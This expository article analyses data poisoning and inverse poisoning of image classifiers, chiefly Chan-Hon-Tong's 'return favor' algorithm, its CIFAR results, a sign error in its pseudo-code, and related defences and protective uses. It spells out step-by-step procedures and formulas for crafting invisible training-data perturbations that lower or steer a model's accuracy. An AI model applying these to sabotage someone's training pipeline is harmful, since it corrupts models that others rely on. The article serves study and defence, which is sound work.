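# Adversarial poisoning and inverse poisoning of deep learning models, and the defences against them

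## What data poisoning is and what a poisoner can change

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of a machine-learning model's training data to change how the model behaves. In adversarial poisoning, small and usually invisible changes to training images make a neural network trained on them perform badly on ordinary images. Inverse poisoning uses the same procedure to raise the network's accuracy on a chosen set of test images. The term comes from *An Algorithm for Generating Invisible Data Poisoning Using Adversarial Noise* (Chan-Hon-Tong, 2018), which uses inverse poisoning as a point of comparison for the attack and does not propose it as a defence.

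Poisoning is older than modern deep learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Two years later another group wrote spam emails full of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on them began to reject legitimate messages. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than a hundred papers, give an example from outside the laboratory, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it. Most later research concerns image classifiers, whose training pictures often come from the open web.

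### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Its output is $F(x;\theta)$, where $x$ is an image and $\theta$ is the set of all the weights. The trainer starts with a set of images that each have a label $y$, such as "ship" or "frog". A loss function $L(F(x;\theta),y)$ gives each prediction a number that is small when the classifier assigns the correct label a high probability and large when it does not.

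Training consists of lowering the total loss over the training set. For this the trainer needs the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$, which holds one slope per weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. The trainer moves every weight a short way against its slope,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, and repeats this with fresh handfuls of examples, often tens of thousands of times.

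The trainer keeps some labelled images out of training and tests the finished model on them, because a large network can reach a low training loss by memorising its examples. A poisoner wants to lower the model's clean accuracy, which is the share of unaltered test examples it classifies correctly. CIFAR-10, a standard collection for such experiments, has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, so random guessing gives 10%. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) reports a clean accuracy of 94.56% for ResNet-18, a common network, trained on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

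### Taking the gradient of the image

Networks compute their gradients by back-propagation, which works backwards from the loss through one layer after another. As Chan-Hon-Tong points out, nothing obliges the calculation to stop at the weights. The same pass gives the slope of the loss with respect to the input, pixel by pixel, and in the usual software a programmer only has to ask for it. One can then hold the weights still and adjust the picture instead:

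$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L), \qquad \text{keeping every pixel value within } \varepsilon \text{ of the original.}$$

After some repetitions the loss is high and the classifier gives a wrong answer, although the picture looks unchanged to a person. Such a picture is called an adversarial example. A usual limit is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, which lets each colour value change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

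A small perturbation can be enough because its effects add up across the whole image. To a first approximation, the most harmful perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon\sum_j |\partial L/\partial x_j|$, a sum over every value in the image. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), and the perturbation pushes each of them in the direction that raises the loss, whereas the effects of random noise of the same strength mostly cancel out. Models that classify other kinds of data can have the same weakness. Chan-Hon-Tong cites a detector of malicious apps whose performance fell from 87% to 66% on malware altered in this way.

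*Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) stresses two further properties of adversarial examples. They have persisted through a decade of changes in network design, and they transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed on one model often works on a separately trained model. Transfer matters a great deal to a poisoner, who can seldom look inside the trainer's model and has to compute perturbations on a surrogate, a model trained to stand in for it.

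An ordinary adversarial example causes a trained classifier to make one wrong prediction at test time. A poisoner uses the same gradient to perturb images before a network trains on them. This is harder because the network's weights will adapt to the perturbed images, and because a single training image has hardly any influence on test accuracy, so the perturbations have to work together.

### Three aims, one of them relevant here

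Availability poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy on clean inputs. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers for a few chosen examples without affecting the others. A backdoor makes the model misclassify any input that carries a trigger, such as a small printed patch, while it classifies other inputs normally.

The subject here is availability poisoning and its inverse. The literature has never settled on a name for availability poisoning. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) lists "availability attacks", "generalization attacks", "delusive attacks" and "perturbative availability poisons", in addition to "unlearnable examples", the usual term when the perturbation is meant to keep networks from learning anything useful from the data.

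Availability poisoning is easier to detect than the other kinds. A trainer who checks the finished model will normally notice the damage because, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, standard performance measures drop sharply. But by then the trainer has paid for the training run and still doesn't know which images caused the damage.

### What the poisoner controls

Poisoners differ in how much of the training set they can reach, how far they can change each example, and whether they can change its label. Cinà and colleagues sort attacks by whether they need to poison at most 10% of the data, up to 30%, or more. The crudest attack changes only labels. This is often impossible because the poisoner doesn't control the labelling. For example, anyone can submit a file to a malware database, but antivirus software assigns its label. The poisoner then has to leave the labels correct, which researchers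 call a clean-label attack.

These limits combine into two quite different tasks, and Chan-Hon-Tong writes both out. Let $A$ be the training process, which turns a data set of $N$ examples into weights. In the classical task the poisoner replaces $k$ examples, a small part of the total, with anything at all:

$$\min_{x_1,\dots,x_k,\;y_1,\dots,y_k} \mathrm{accuracy}\big(A(x_1,\dots,x_N,\;y_1,\dots,y_N)\big).$$

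In the invisible version the labels stay as they are and each altered image must remain close to its original:

$$\min_{\|\delta_1\|\le\varepsilon,\;\dots,\;\|\delta_k\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{accuracy}\big(A(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_k+\delta_k,\;x_{k+1},\dots,x_N,\;y_1,\dots,y_N)\big).$$

The second task restricts the poisoner more, so the poisoning does less damage for the same $k$. Chan-Hon-Tong argues for this task on the grounds that an expert may look through the data before training and would immediately see a wrong label or a distorted picture. The poisoner can make up for smaller changes by altering more samples. *Learning to Confuse* (2019) contrasts earlier poisoning, which mostly modified as few samples as possible, with its own method, which keeps the noise as small as possible and spreads it across many samples.

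A simple example shows how a poisoner can alter fewer training points but change each one more, and still have the same effect. The "model" is the average of the training numbers, and its error is its distance from the average of the test numbers. A poisoner who alters a share $p$ of the training numbers by at most $\varepsilon$ each can shift the model, and so raise its error, by at most $p\varepsilon$. Reaching that limit requires moving all of the altered numbers in the same direction. Moving every number by 1 shifts the average as much as moving one number in a hundred by 100. This equivalence is not guaranteed for deep networks. Altering the whole training set affects them differently enough from altering a few percent of it that results from the first case are a poor guide to the second.

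Poisoners also differ in how much they know. In a white-box attack, the poisoner knows the training data, the model and its settings. This is rarely realistic, but it gives the worst case for judging a defence. In a black-box attack, the poisoner knows almost nothing, so he crafts the poison on a surrogate model and relies on it transferring to the real one. Many attacks assume partial knowledge. Fowl and colleagues, for example, assume a poisoner who can alter the training data but does not know the trainer's architecture, starting weights or training routine.

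Cinà and colleagues found that some attacks depend on the poisoner knowing the test data, even though the papers describing them had not mentioned this assumption. An attack fitted to particular test images may not work on others, even others of the same class. Chan-Hon-Tong explicitly assumes that the poisoner knows the test images but cannot change them.

### The two-level problem

All of this fits into one formula. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the source from which clean images come, and let the poisoner choose a perturbation $\delta_i$ for each training image $x_i$. In the form that Fowl and colleagues give it, the poisoner solves

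$$\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[L(F(x;\theta(\delta)),y)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_\theta \sum_i L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta),y_i).$$

The second line describes the trainer, who is unaware of the poisoner's plan and picks the weights with the lowest loss on the perturbed training set. The first line describes the poisoner, who picks the perturbations so that those weights have the highest possible average loss on clean images. The poisoner maximizes loss instead of minimizing accuracy because accuracy changes in steps, one test image at a time, and has no useful gradient. The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, so the limit applies to every pixel. If the poisoner can change only part of the data, $\delta_i=0$ for the rest.

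For simple models an exact attack is feasible. At the trained weights the gradient of the training loss is zero, and differentiating that condition shows how the weights move when the data move:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\delta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta},$$

where $L_{\text{train}}$ is the sum in the trainer's line and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the weights. In 2012 Battista Biggio and colleagues took this route against support vector machines, a type of classifier whose training has a single best solution. For a deep network it breaks down. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so $H$ would have more than a hundred trillion entries. Besides, the starting condition barely holds, since trainers usually stop short of an exact minimum and a different random start leads to different weights.

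The other exact method treats the whole training run as one calculation and back-propagates through all of it. Fowl and colleagues call this intractable for neural networks because each small improvement to the perturbations would require unrolling the entire run again. In 2017, an earlier group had shortened the calculation to a few training steps, but reported that this did not work against deep networks.

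Practical methods therefore solve an easier problem instead. Fowl and colleagues train a surrogate on clean data, freeze it, and compute ordinary adversarial examples against it, which removes the trainer's optimisation from the problem. Chan-Hon-Tong first chooses bad parameters, called desired weights, and then alters the data to push training toward them. Neither method guarantees that the poison will work, so testing it requires training a network on the poisoned data and measuring its accuracy on clean data.

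Inverse poisoning only changes "max" to "min" in the first line of the formula. The perturbations then lead an unsuspecting trainer to weights with a low loss on clean test images. This aim is close to that of machine teaching, which studies how to choose training data for a learner whose desired end state is known. The trainer and the person altering the data no longer work against each other, but their problems still differ, because the trainer lowers the loss on the training set while the other person lowers it on the test set. It also becomes hard to succeed without knowledge of the test data. In the toy case, a saboteur can do harm by pushing all the training numbers far enough in either direction, but a helper has to know which side the test average lies on.

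### When the poisoner owns the data

Cinà and colleagues call perturbing nearly every training image "a very demanding setting" and doubt that an attacker could do it when the data come from many independent people. This objection is strong against sabotage but much weaker against the use that Fowl and colleagues describe, because there the poisoner already holds all the images. In their example, a social media company alters its users' photographs before displaying them, so that scraped copies are useless for training.

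Individuals can do the same on a smaller scale. *Fawkes* (2020) describes a program that slightly changes a person's photographs before she posts them. A face-recognition model trained on the changed photographs learns the wrong features for her. The model appears to work because it recognises her in the changed photographs, but it mistakes her for somebody else in an unaltered image from a surveillance camera. By April 2021 people had downloaded the program 500,000 times, according to *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021).

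The mathematics is the same when someone poisons data to protect it, but sympathy shifts from the trainer to the poisoner. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) separates such protection from availability poisoning mainly by intent. Papers use conflicting names for the two sides. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues follow the custom of the field and call the person with the photographs the "attacker" and the company that wants to identify her the "defender", while Zhang and colleagues call her the "protector" and the company the "adversary". The words "poisoner" for whoever alters the data and "trainer" for whoever trains on them leave open who is in the right. A "defence" is then anything that restores the trainer's clean accuracy, including a method for getting round the protection someone has added to her photographs.

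The two kinds of poisoner also need different things to succeed. If a trainer spots the poisoned images and throws them away, a saboteur has largely failed, but an owner who wanted nobody to train on her pictures has succeeded. The owner's protection has to last longer, though. A saboteur may need the poison to work only once, in the next training run, while an owner needs it to work for as long as her face stays recognisable, against every model that anyone later trains on the scraped copies. She cannot revise a perturbation after the scraper has taken the picture, so the trainer can wait for a newer model. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that Fawkes, released in July 2020, no longer protected users against MagFace, a face-recognition model that appeared in March 2021. Five years later, Zhang and colleagues still find that researchers test most protections of this sort mainly against trainers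 who adapt little or not at all. With adversarial examples at test time, the person in front of the camera has the advantage, because the company has to commit to a recogniser first and the person can adapt to it.

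## An algorithm that steers training toward chosen weights

To learn exactly how one changed pixel affects clean accuracy, a poisoner would have to train one model with the change and another without it. Chan-Hon-Tong, a researcher at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, avoids this by first choosing the weights that training should produce, then altering each image separately so that those weights classify it better. The method is called the "return favor" algorithm because the poisoner raises the images' scores under the desired weights and hopes that training will produce those weights in return.

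### The procedure

The algorithm assumes that the trainer takes a network somebody else has trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, freezes it, and trains only a new last layer. The frozen network turns each image $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $G(x)$. The new layer is a linear support vector machine (SVM) that learns to classify images from these features. People often work this way when they have few images of their own. The weights $\theta$ are those of the last layer alone, and with two classes the model's score for an image is the scalar product $\theta\cdot G(x)$, whose sign decides the class.

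The poisoner proceeds as follows.

1. Obtain desired weights $\theta_{\text{des}}$ for the last layer that do badly on the test set.
2. Attach them to a copy of the frozen network.
3. Run each training image forward and backward through this combined network, and keep the gradient with respect to the image.
4. Shift every pixel value by one brightness level, up or down depending on the sign of the gradient there. (For data that are not whole numbers, take a step of length one along the gradient instead.)
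5. Hand the images over with their original labels and let the trainer train normally.

The poisoner can repeat steps 3 and 4, changing each pixel by at most one more level each time. None of the steps requires simulating the trainer's run.

### Replacing test accuracy, then replacing training

The poisoner wants to minimise the test accuracy of the weights that the training process $A$ produces. The algorithm first replaces the accuracy with something easier to compute, then does the same for $A$.

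The desired weights take the place of accuracy. Instead of asking for a low score on the test set, the poisoner asks for trained weights close to $\theta_{\text{des}}$:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\;\big\|\theta_{\text{des}}-A(x_1+\delta_1,\dots,x_N+\delta_N,\,y_1,\dots,y_N)\big\|.$$

The squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their scalar product. Chan-Hon-Tong observes that training gives weights of roughly constant length, so the poisoner can maximise the scalar product $\theta_{\text{des}}\cdot A(\dots)$ instead of minimising the distance. $\theta_{\text{des}}$ now contains everything the poisoner knows about the test set. Maximising the product only helps if accuracy falls steadily as the weights approach $\theta_{\text{des}}$, which is plausible for a single linear layer, where a small change of weights changes every score a little.

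The training process $A$ is still there. To remove it, the poisoner stops asking where training will end and asks only how well the desired weights fit each altered image:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon}\; L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta_{\text{des}}),\,y_i\big)\qquad\text{for each } i \text{ separately.}$$

The trainer looks for weights with a low loss on the training set, so the poisoner makes $\theta_{\text{des}}$ a better solution to the trainer's problem by lowering its loss on that set. The poisoner computes the perturbations one at a time, but they work together because they are all computed for the same weights.

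This reasoning has an obvious gap, because many other weights may fit the altered images equally well, and the trainer could end up with any of them. Chan-Hon-Tong calls the assumption "far from trivial" and relies on experiments to support it.

Some theoretical support came later from a neighbouring problem. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, also start from a target model, an idea they trace to work by Mei and Zhu in 2015. Their poisoner adds new examples, with any features and labels, to the training set of a simple model whose loss is convex (it has no false minima). At each round the poisoner trains on everything so far, which gives weights $\theta_t$, and then adds the example that maximises

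$$L(F(x;\theta_t),y)-L(F(x;\theta_{\text{des}}),y).$$

Suya and colleagues prove that the trained model converges to the target. Under standard conditions, the largest remaining difference in loss after $T$ additions is at most of the order of $\log T/T$.

So the recipe that provably works requires both a low loss under the desired weights and a high loss under the current weights. The return favor algorithm leaves out the second requirement. A poisoner who follows it may use part of the perturbation on changes that make a picture easier for every model, which don't push the weights in any particular direction. The omission matters less when the desired weights are roughly the opposite of the trainer's, as in Chan-Hon-Tong's experiment, because a change that lowers the loss under one set then tends to raise it under the other.

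In a more recent attack, the poisoner calculates how the data will steer training instead of hoping that training will favour the chosen weights. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) applies this to world models, which predict the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. The poisoner again picks a harmful target model first, then alters the data so that the gradient ordinary fine-tuning computes from them points the same way as the gradient that would lead to the target. Only the direction has to match, because the length varies with things like the batch size and the scale of the model.

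### A sign error in the pseudo-code

In the explanation that Chan-Hon-Tong gives in words, the poisoner alters each image so that it scores higher under the desired weights. The pseudo-code in the same paper does the opposite. It computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and adds its sign to the image:

$$x' = x+\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(F(x;\theta_{\text{des}}),y)\big).$$

Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so adding its gradient raises the loss and lowers the score. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this step as a fast way to make a trained model fail.

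Only the explanation in words fits the argument, so the plus sign should be a minus. The experimental results also support a minus sign. Chan-Hon-Tong's desired weights were the negative of weights trained on the test set. With a plus sign, each image would become easier for the original, un-negated weights, so the poisoned training set should have made the model better on the test set, but it made the model much worse.

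Someone reproducing the attack could also keep the plus sign and attach the un-negated weights. With two classes this gives the same images, because lowering the loss under $-\theta$ and raising it under $\theta$ require the same change. With more classes, both versions push an image away from its own class, but toward different wrong classes. The poisoned training images can therefore be seen as adversarial examples against a model trained on the test set.

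### Why one brightness level can matter

A simpler learner shows the mechanism without any approximation. Give each image a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and let the learner's weights be the average of label times input:

$$w=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i x_i .$$

The learner classifies a new image by the sign of $w\cdot x$. If the classes are equally large, $w$ is half the difference between the average positive image and the average negative image.

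The poisoner wants to move $w$ in the direction of a unit vector $v$. An image's score under $v$ is $y\,(v\cdot x)$. Among all changes of at most $e$ per pixel, the one that raises this score most is $e\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(v)$. The positive images thus all receive one faint pattern and the negative images its reverse. After retraining, the weights are

$$w'=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N y_i\big(x_i+e\,y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(v)\big)=w+e\,\mathrm{sign}(v),$$

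because $y_i^2=1$. Here the favour really does come back: raising every image's score under $v$ moves the weights toward $v$, and the opposite sign would have moved them away.

The distance moved along $v$ is $e\,(v\cdot\mathrm{sign}(v))=e\sum_j|v_j|$. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. If the entries of $v$ all have the same size, each has absolute value $1/\sqrt{3072}\approx 0.018$, and these absolute values sum to about 55.4. With $e=1/255$, which is one brightness level, the weights move about 0.22 along $v$, although no weight moves by more than 0.004.

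This is the sum over pixels that Goodfellow and colleagues use to explain adversarial examples. In poisoning, the changes also add up over the images. If the poisoner gave each of 50,000 images its own random pattern of plus and minus one level, the patterns would nearly cancel in the average, and $w$ would typically move about 0.00002 along $v$. The coordinated patterns move $w$ about 12,000 times as far.

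Whether 0.22 is large depends on the length of $w$. Suppose the average ship and the average frog differ by ten levels at a typical pixel. The weight there is then five levels, so one pass of the algorithm shifts it by a fifth of its value and three passes by three fifths. A change of three levels is hard to see among the much larger differences within any one photograph, but the learner has averaged most of those differences away.

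The same example shows what knowledge of the test set is worth. Let $w_{\text{test}}$ be the average of label times input over the test images, and let $v$ point in exactly the opposite direction. The average of $y\,(w'\cdot x)$ over the test images, which is positive when the learner tends to be right, then becomes

$$w'\cdot w_{\text{test}}=w\cdot w_{\text{test}}-e\sum_j|w_{\text{test},j}|.$$

The poison is certain to lower the average score on these images, but it works on other images only to the extent that they resemble the test set.

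A real SVM's weights are also a sum of label times features, but training gives each example its own coefficient instead of weighting all examples equally. Examples that the model classifies correctly and outside the margin get a coefficient of zero. The frozen network computes the features from the pixels, so a uniform change to the pixels does not produce a uniform change in the features.

### The experiment

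Chan-Hon-Tong used the first layers of VGG, an image network, as the frozen part, with their ImageNet weights, and trained the SVM with the default settings of a standard software package. Since SVM training has a single best solution, a second run on the same data should give the same weights, and the measured losses can't come from an unlucky random start.

Chan-Hon-Tong got the desired weights by training the same kind of SVM on the test images and reversing its weights. Chan-Hon-Tong then added the poison to the training images of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, a companion set with a hundred classes. Clean accuracy changed as follows.

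| Training images altered | Passes | Largest change per pixel | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 levels | 75% | 53% |
| All | 1 | 1 level | 63% | 40% |
| All | 3 | 3 levels | 48% | 22% |
| Random half | 1 | 1 level | 69% | 44% |

When the poisoner altered only one image in a hundred, the effect was small. We would expect this from the averaging learner, because altering a share $p$ of the images moves its weights $p$ times as far as altering all of them. On CIFAR-10, poisoning half the data lowered accuracy by 6 points and poisoning all of it by 12, so poisoning a hundredth would lower it by about a tenth of a point. The losses on CIFAR-100 were less proportional, at 9 points for half the data and 13 for all of it.

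Even the strongest poison left the models far above guessing, which gives 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, so the trained weights had evidently moved only part of the way toward the desired ones. Chan-Hon-Tong also attacked the unpoisoned models the usual way, by perturbing the test images. This lowered accuracy by 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 15 on CIFAR-100, compared with 12 and 13 for one pass of poison. An attacker who knows the test images but cannot change them can therefore still do a surprisingly large part of the damage. Poisoning toward weights that do well on the test set raised accuracy instead.

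The starting accuracies of 75% and 53% are low because the trainer reuses features from unrelated photographs. These figures can't show how much damage the same poison would do to a better model.

### The rotation argument

Chan-Hon-Tong offers no proof for the return favor algorithm, but an appendix gives a different algorithm with some theoretical support. The second algorithm applies only to two-class problems where the poisoner can alter every training image.

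Let $\theta_{\text{fair}}$ be the weights that the trainer would get from clean data, and write $u_n=G(x_n)$ for the features of image $n$. The poisoner computes new features for each image,

$$u_n' = u_n+\tau\,(\theta_{\text{fair}}\cdot u_n)\,\theta_{\text{des}}-\tau\,(\theta_{\text{des}}\cdot u_n)\,\theta_{\text{fair}},$$

with a small number $\tau$, and then searches by gradient descent for an invisible perturbation that gives the image these features.

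The formula turns all the feature vectors slightly, in the plane that contains $\theta_{\text{fair}}$ and $\theta_{\text{des}}$. It is not quite a rotation, but the lengths and angles it changes differ from the originals only by amounts of order $\tau^2$. An SVM depends on its data only through lengths and angles, so if all the data turn, the solution turns with them. The trainer therefore gets, approximately,

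$$\theta_{\text{new}}\approx\theta_{\text{fair}}+\tau\,\|\theta_{\text{fair}}\|^2\,\theta_{\text{des}}-\tau\,(\theta_{\text{des}}\cdot\theta_{\text{fair}})\,\theta_{\text{fair}}.$$

Taking the scalar product with $\theta_{\text{des}}$ gives the old value $\theta_{\text{fair}}\cdot\theta_{\text{des}}$ plus

$$\tau\big(\|\theta_{\text{fair}}\|^2\|\theta_{\text{des}}\|^2-(\theta_{\text{fair}}\cdot\theta_{\text{des}})^2\big)=\tau\,\|\theta_{\text{fair}}\|^2\|\theta_{\text{des}}\|^2\sin^2\varphi,$$

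where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two weight vectors. This is never negative, so the trained weights move toward the desired ones.

The features don't move at all, however, if $\theta_{\text{des}}$ points exactly opposite to $\theta_{\text{fair}}$, because the two added terms in the formula for $u_n'$ cancel. Chan-Hon-Tong does not mention this exception, which matters because a saboteur would like the trainer to learn the opposite of a good classifier. Weights trained on the test set will differ somewhat from weights trained on the training set, so the argument would still apply to the reversed weights in the main experiment, though they may be nearly opposite to $\theta_{\text{fair}}$.

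Chan-Hon-Tong concedes that choosing $\tau$ is also a problem. A small value keeps the approximation accurate but has little poisoning effect. A large value may poison more, but the guarantee no longer holds.

The most doubtful assumption is that an invisible change to the image can produce the features the poisoner wants. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) met this difficulty in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, in almost the same setting: a frozen network, a trainable last layer, CIFAR-10 images and target weights chosen beforehand. When they inserted poisoned feature vectors directly, up to 3% of the training set, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 53.1%. When they had to find images that produced such features and still looked much like real photographs, accuracy fell by only 6.3 points, compared with 36.6 before. Their poisoner adds a few examples, each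 of which must have a large effect, whereas shifting the whole data set slightly requires a smaller change to each image. Still, the appendix includes no experiment showing that the perturbations exist.

### Frozen features and a known test set

Chan-Hon-Tong's poisoner has a large advantage because it computes the perturbations through the same network that the trainer uses. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a poison's effect depends on this advantage, using a different kind of poison and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy fell to 28% when the poisoner's copy of the network had the same pretrained weights as the trainer's, but stayed at 45% or higher when the trainer started from other pretrained weights.

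Poison designed without accounting for frozen layers often fails against them. With one poison that Wang and colleagues tried, clean accuracy was 14% when the trainer trained every layer, but 79% when the trainer froze the first two of the network's four blocks. Their explanation is that pretrained early layers respond mostly to the coarse patterns of natural images and pass on little of a fine-grained perturbation. Lu and colleagues likewise report that a poison from 2021, which lowers the accuracy of networks trained from scratch by about 75 points, lowered it by fewer than 8 when only a last layer was trained on frozen features. By comparison, a loss of 27 points on CIFAR-10 from changes of at most three levels is considerable, but a good deal of it is probably due to the matching network.

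If the trainer updates the whole network, the features change during training. A last layer that was bad for the old features may not be bad for the new ones, so there is no fixed $\theta_{\text{des}}$ to steer the last layer toward. One could choose desired weights for all the layers, but the 2018 experiments did not test this. Other methods have since worked without desired weights. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) computes perturbations that tie images to wrong labels, using only the training data and a pretrained surrogate. The perturbations reduced the accuracy of a fully fine-tuned, pretrained VGG-11 from 88% to 22% on CIFAR-10 and from 64% to 27% on CIFAR-100. They can change each pixel by up to eight levels, so these drops are not directly comparable with those of 2018.

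The poisoner must also know the test set, because the desired weights are computed from it. Chan-Hon-Tong calls these weights a "bottleneck" of the method. A poisoner without the test images could collect other pictures of the same classes, train an SVM on those and reverse it. It is unclear whether that would work, because Chan-Hon-Tong measured the damage on the same 10,000 images that had supplied the desired weights, and part of the damage may be peculiar to them. There is some reason to suspect so, since perturbations computed from fairly trained weights, which contain no information from the test images, lowered accuracy by at most 2 points. This could be checked by computing the desired weights from half of the test set and measuring accuracy on the other half, but Chan-Hon-Tong reports no such experiment.

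## Inverse poisoning, or changing training data to raise test accuracy

The return favor algorithm works with any desired weights. Chan-Hon-Tong calls it inverse poisoning when those weights do very well on the test set instead of very badly. The poisoner trains an SVM on the test images and keeps its weights instead of reversing them. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 75% to 82% after one pass of the algorithm and to 92% after three. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 53% to 66% and then to 78%. Chan-Hon-Tong calls the three-pass results better than the honest state of the art and equates the gain with three years of research on CIFAR. The CIFAR-10 comparison is too generous, since an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on clean images does better. Still, 92% is high for a single linear layer on features that a network learned from unrelated photographs.

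### Gains and losses from the same perturbation

Three passes of poisoning lowered test accuracy by 27 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 31 on CIFAR-100, while three passes of inverse poisoning raised it by 17 and 25. Percentage points are a poor way to compare the two, because a model with 75% accuracy can gain at most 25 points but can lose many more. Raising its accuracy from 75% to 92% means correcting about two thirds of its errors.

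A fairer comparison uses margins. The margin of a test image is the score of its correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so the model is right when the margin is positive. If the margins follow a bell curve with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, the accuracy is $\Phi(m/s)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. An accuracy of 75% corresponds to $m/s=0.67$, 92% to 1.41 and 48% to $-0.05$. On this measure, three passes of inverse poisoning raised the average margin on CIFAR-10 by 0.73 standard deviations, and three passes of poisoning lowered it by 0.72.

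| Data set | Passes | Accuracy after poisoning | Accuracy without changes | Accuracy after inverse poisoning | Shift down | Shift up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 63% | 75% | 82% | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 48% | 75% | 92% | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 40% | 53% | 66% | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3 | 22% | 53% | 78% | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Poisoning is stronger in two rows, and the other two are too close to separate when accuracies are whole percentages. The bell curve is only a rough assumption, but the ceiling on accuracy seems to explain most of the apparent weakness of inverse poisoning. This makes sense because no step of the algorithm depends on whether the desired weights are good or bad.

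### Why the gain is not better generalisation

The poisoner trained the desired weights on the test images and their labels, so the weights contain information about which label belongs to which test image. The perturbations carry some of this information into the training images, and training carries it into the last layer. The trainer never uses a test image but ends up with a model partly fitted to the test set. Chan-Hon-Tong calls the gain in test accuracy unsurprising because the weights "contain knowledge from the testing set".

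The averaging learner from the previous section shows how much such leakage can raise test accuracy by itself. Suppose all the images are labelled by coin toss, so that there is nothing to learn and a learner trained on unpoisoned data gets 50%. There are $N$ training images and $M$ test images, each with $d$ independent values that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The poisoner computes $w_{\text{test}}$, the average of label times input over the test images, and adds $e\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{\text{test}})$ to every training image, where $y$ is that image's label. This changes the trained weights from $w$ to $w+e\,\mathrm{sign}(w_{\text{test}})$.

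Every test image contributed a little to $w_{\text{test}}$, so the signs of $w_{\text{test}}$ match that image, multiplied by its label, slightly more often than chance. The expected score of a test image is therefore not zero but $e\,d\sqrt{2/(\pi M)}$. The scores have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{d(e^2+1/N)}$, which gives

$$\text{test accuracy}\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2d}{\pi M}}\;\frac{e}{\sqrt{e^2+1/N}}\right).$$

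CIFAR-10 has $d=3072$, $M=10{,}000$ and $N=50{,}000$. If a pixel value typically varies by 60 brightness levels, a change of one level means $e=1/60$, which gives a test accuracy of about 67%, while accuracy on any other images is still 50%. Real photographs allow less leakage than this because neighbouring pixels are similar, so each image has fewer independent values.

Part of the gain on CIFAR may nevertheless be real. The test set adds 10,000 labelled examples of the same classes, which should help a little with other pictures too. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could compute the desired weights from half of the test set and measure accuracy on the other half. Any gain there would be real. The experimenter should also train a model on the original training images plus the first half of the test set, because adding those 5,000 labelled pictures openly is a much simpler way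 to use them. Chan-Hon-Tong did neither, and nobody else seems to have published this experiment.

The test with fairly trained weights is the nearest thing to a control. Perturbations computed from those weights hardly changed accuracy, which suggests that the algorithm doesn't improve a data set without information from outside it. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Chan-Hon-Tong describes those perturbations as adversarial. That would mean they made the images harder to classify with the fair weights, whereas inverse poisoning makes images easier to classify with the desired weights.

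### Machine teaching

Inverse poisoning is related to machine teaching, an older idea that Chan-Hon-Tong does not cite. Zhu (2015), in *Machine Teaching*, calls machine teaching an inverse problem to machine learning because it goes from a model to data rather than from data to a model.

Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, give the example of a learner that has to find the threshold between 0 and 1 at which a label changes from negative to positive. It needs about 1,000 randomly drawn examples to get within 0.001 of the threshold. If it can choose which points to have labelled, it can halve the remaining interval each time and needs about 10. A teacher who knows the answer can teach the learner with two examples, one just below the threshold and one just above.

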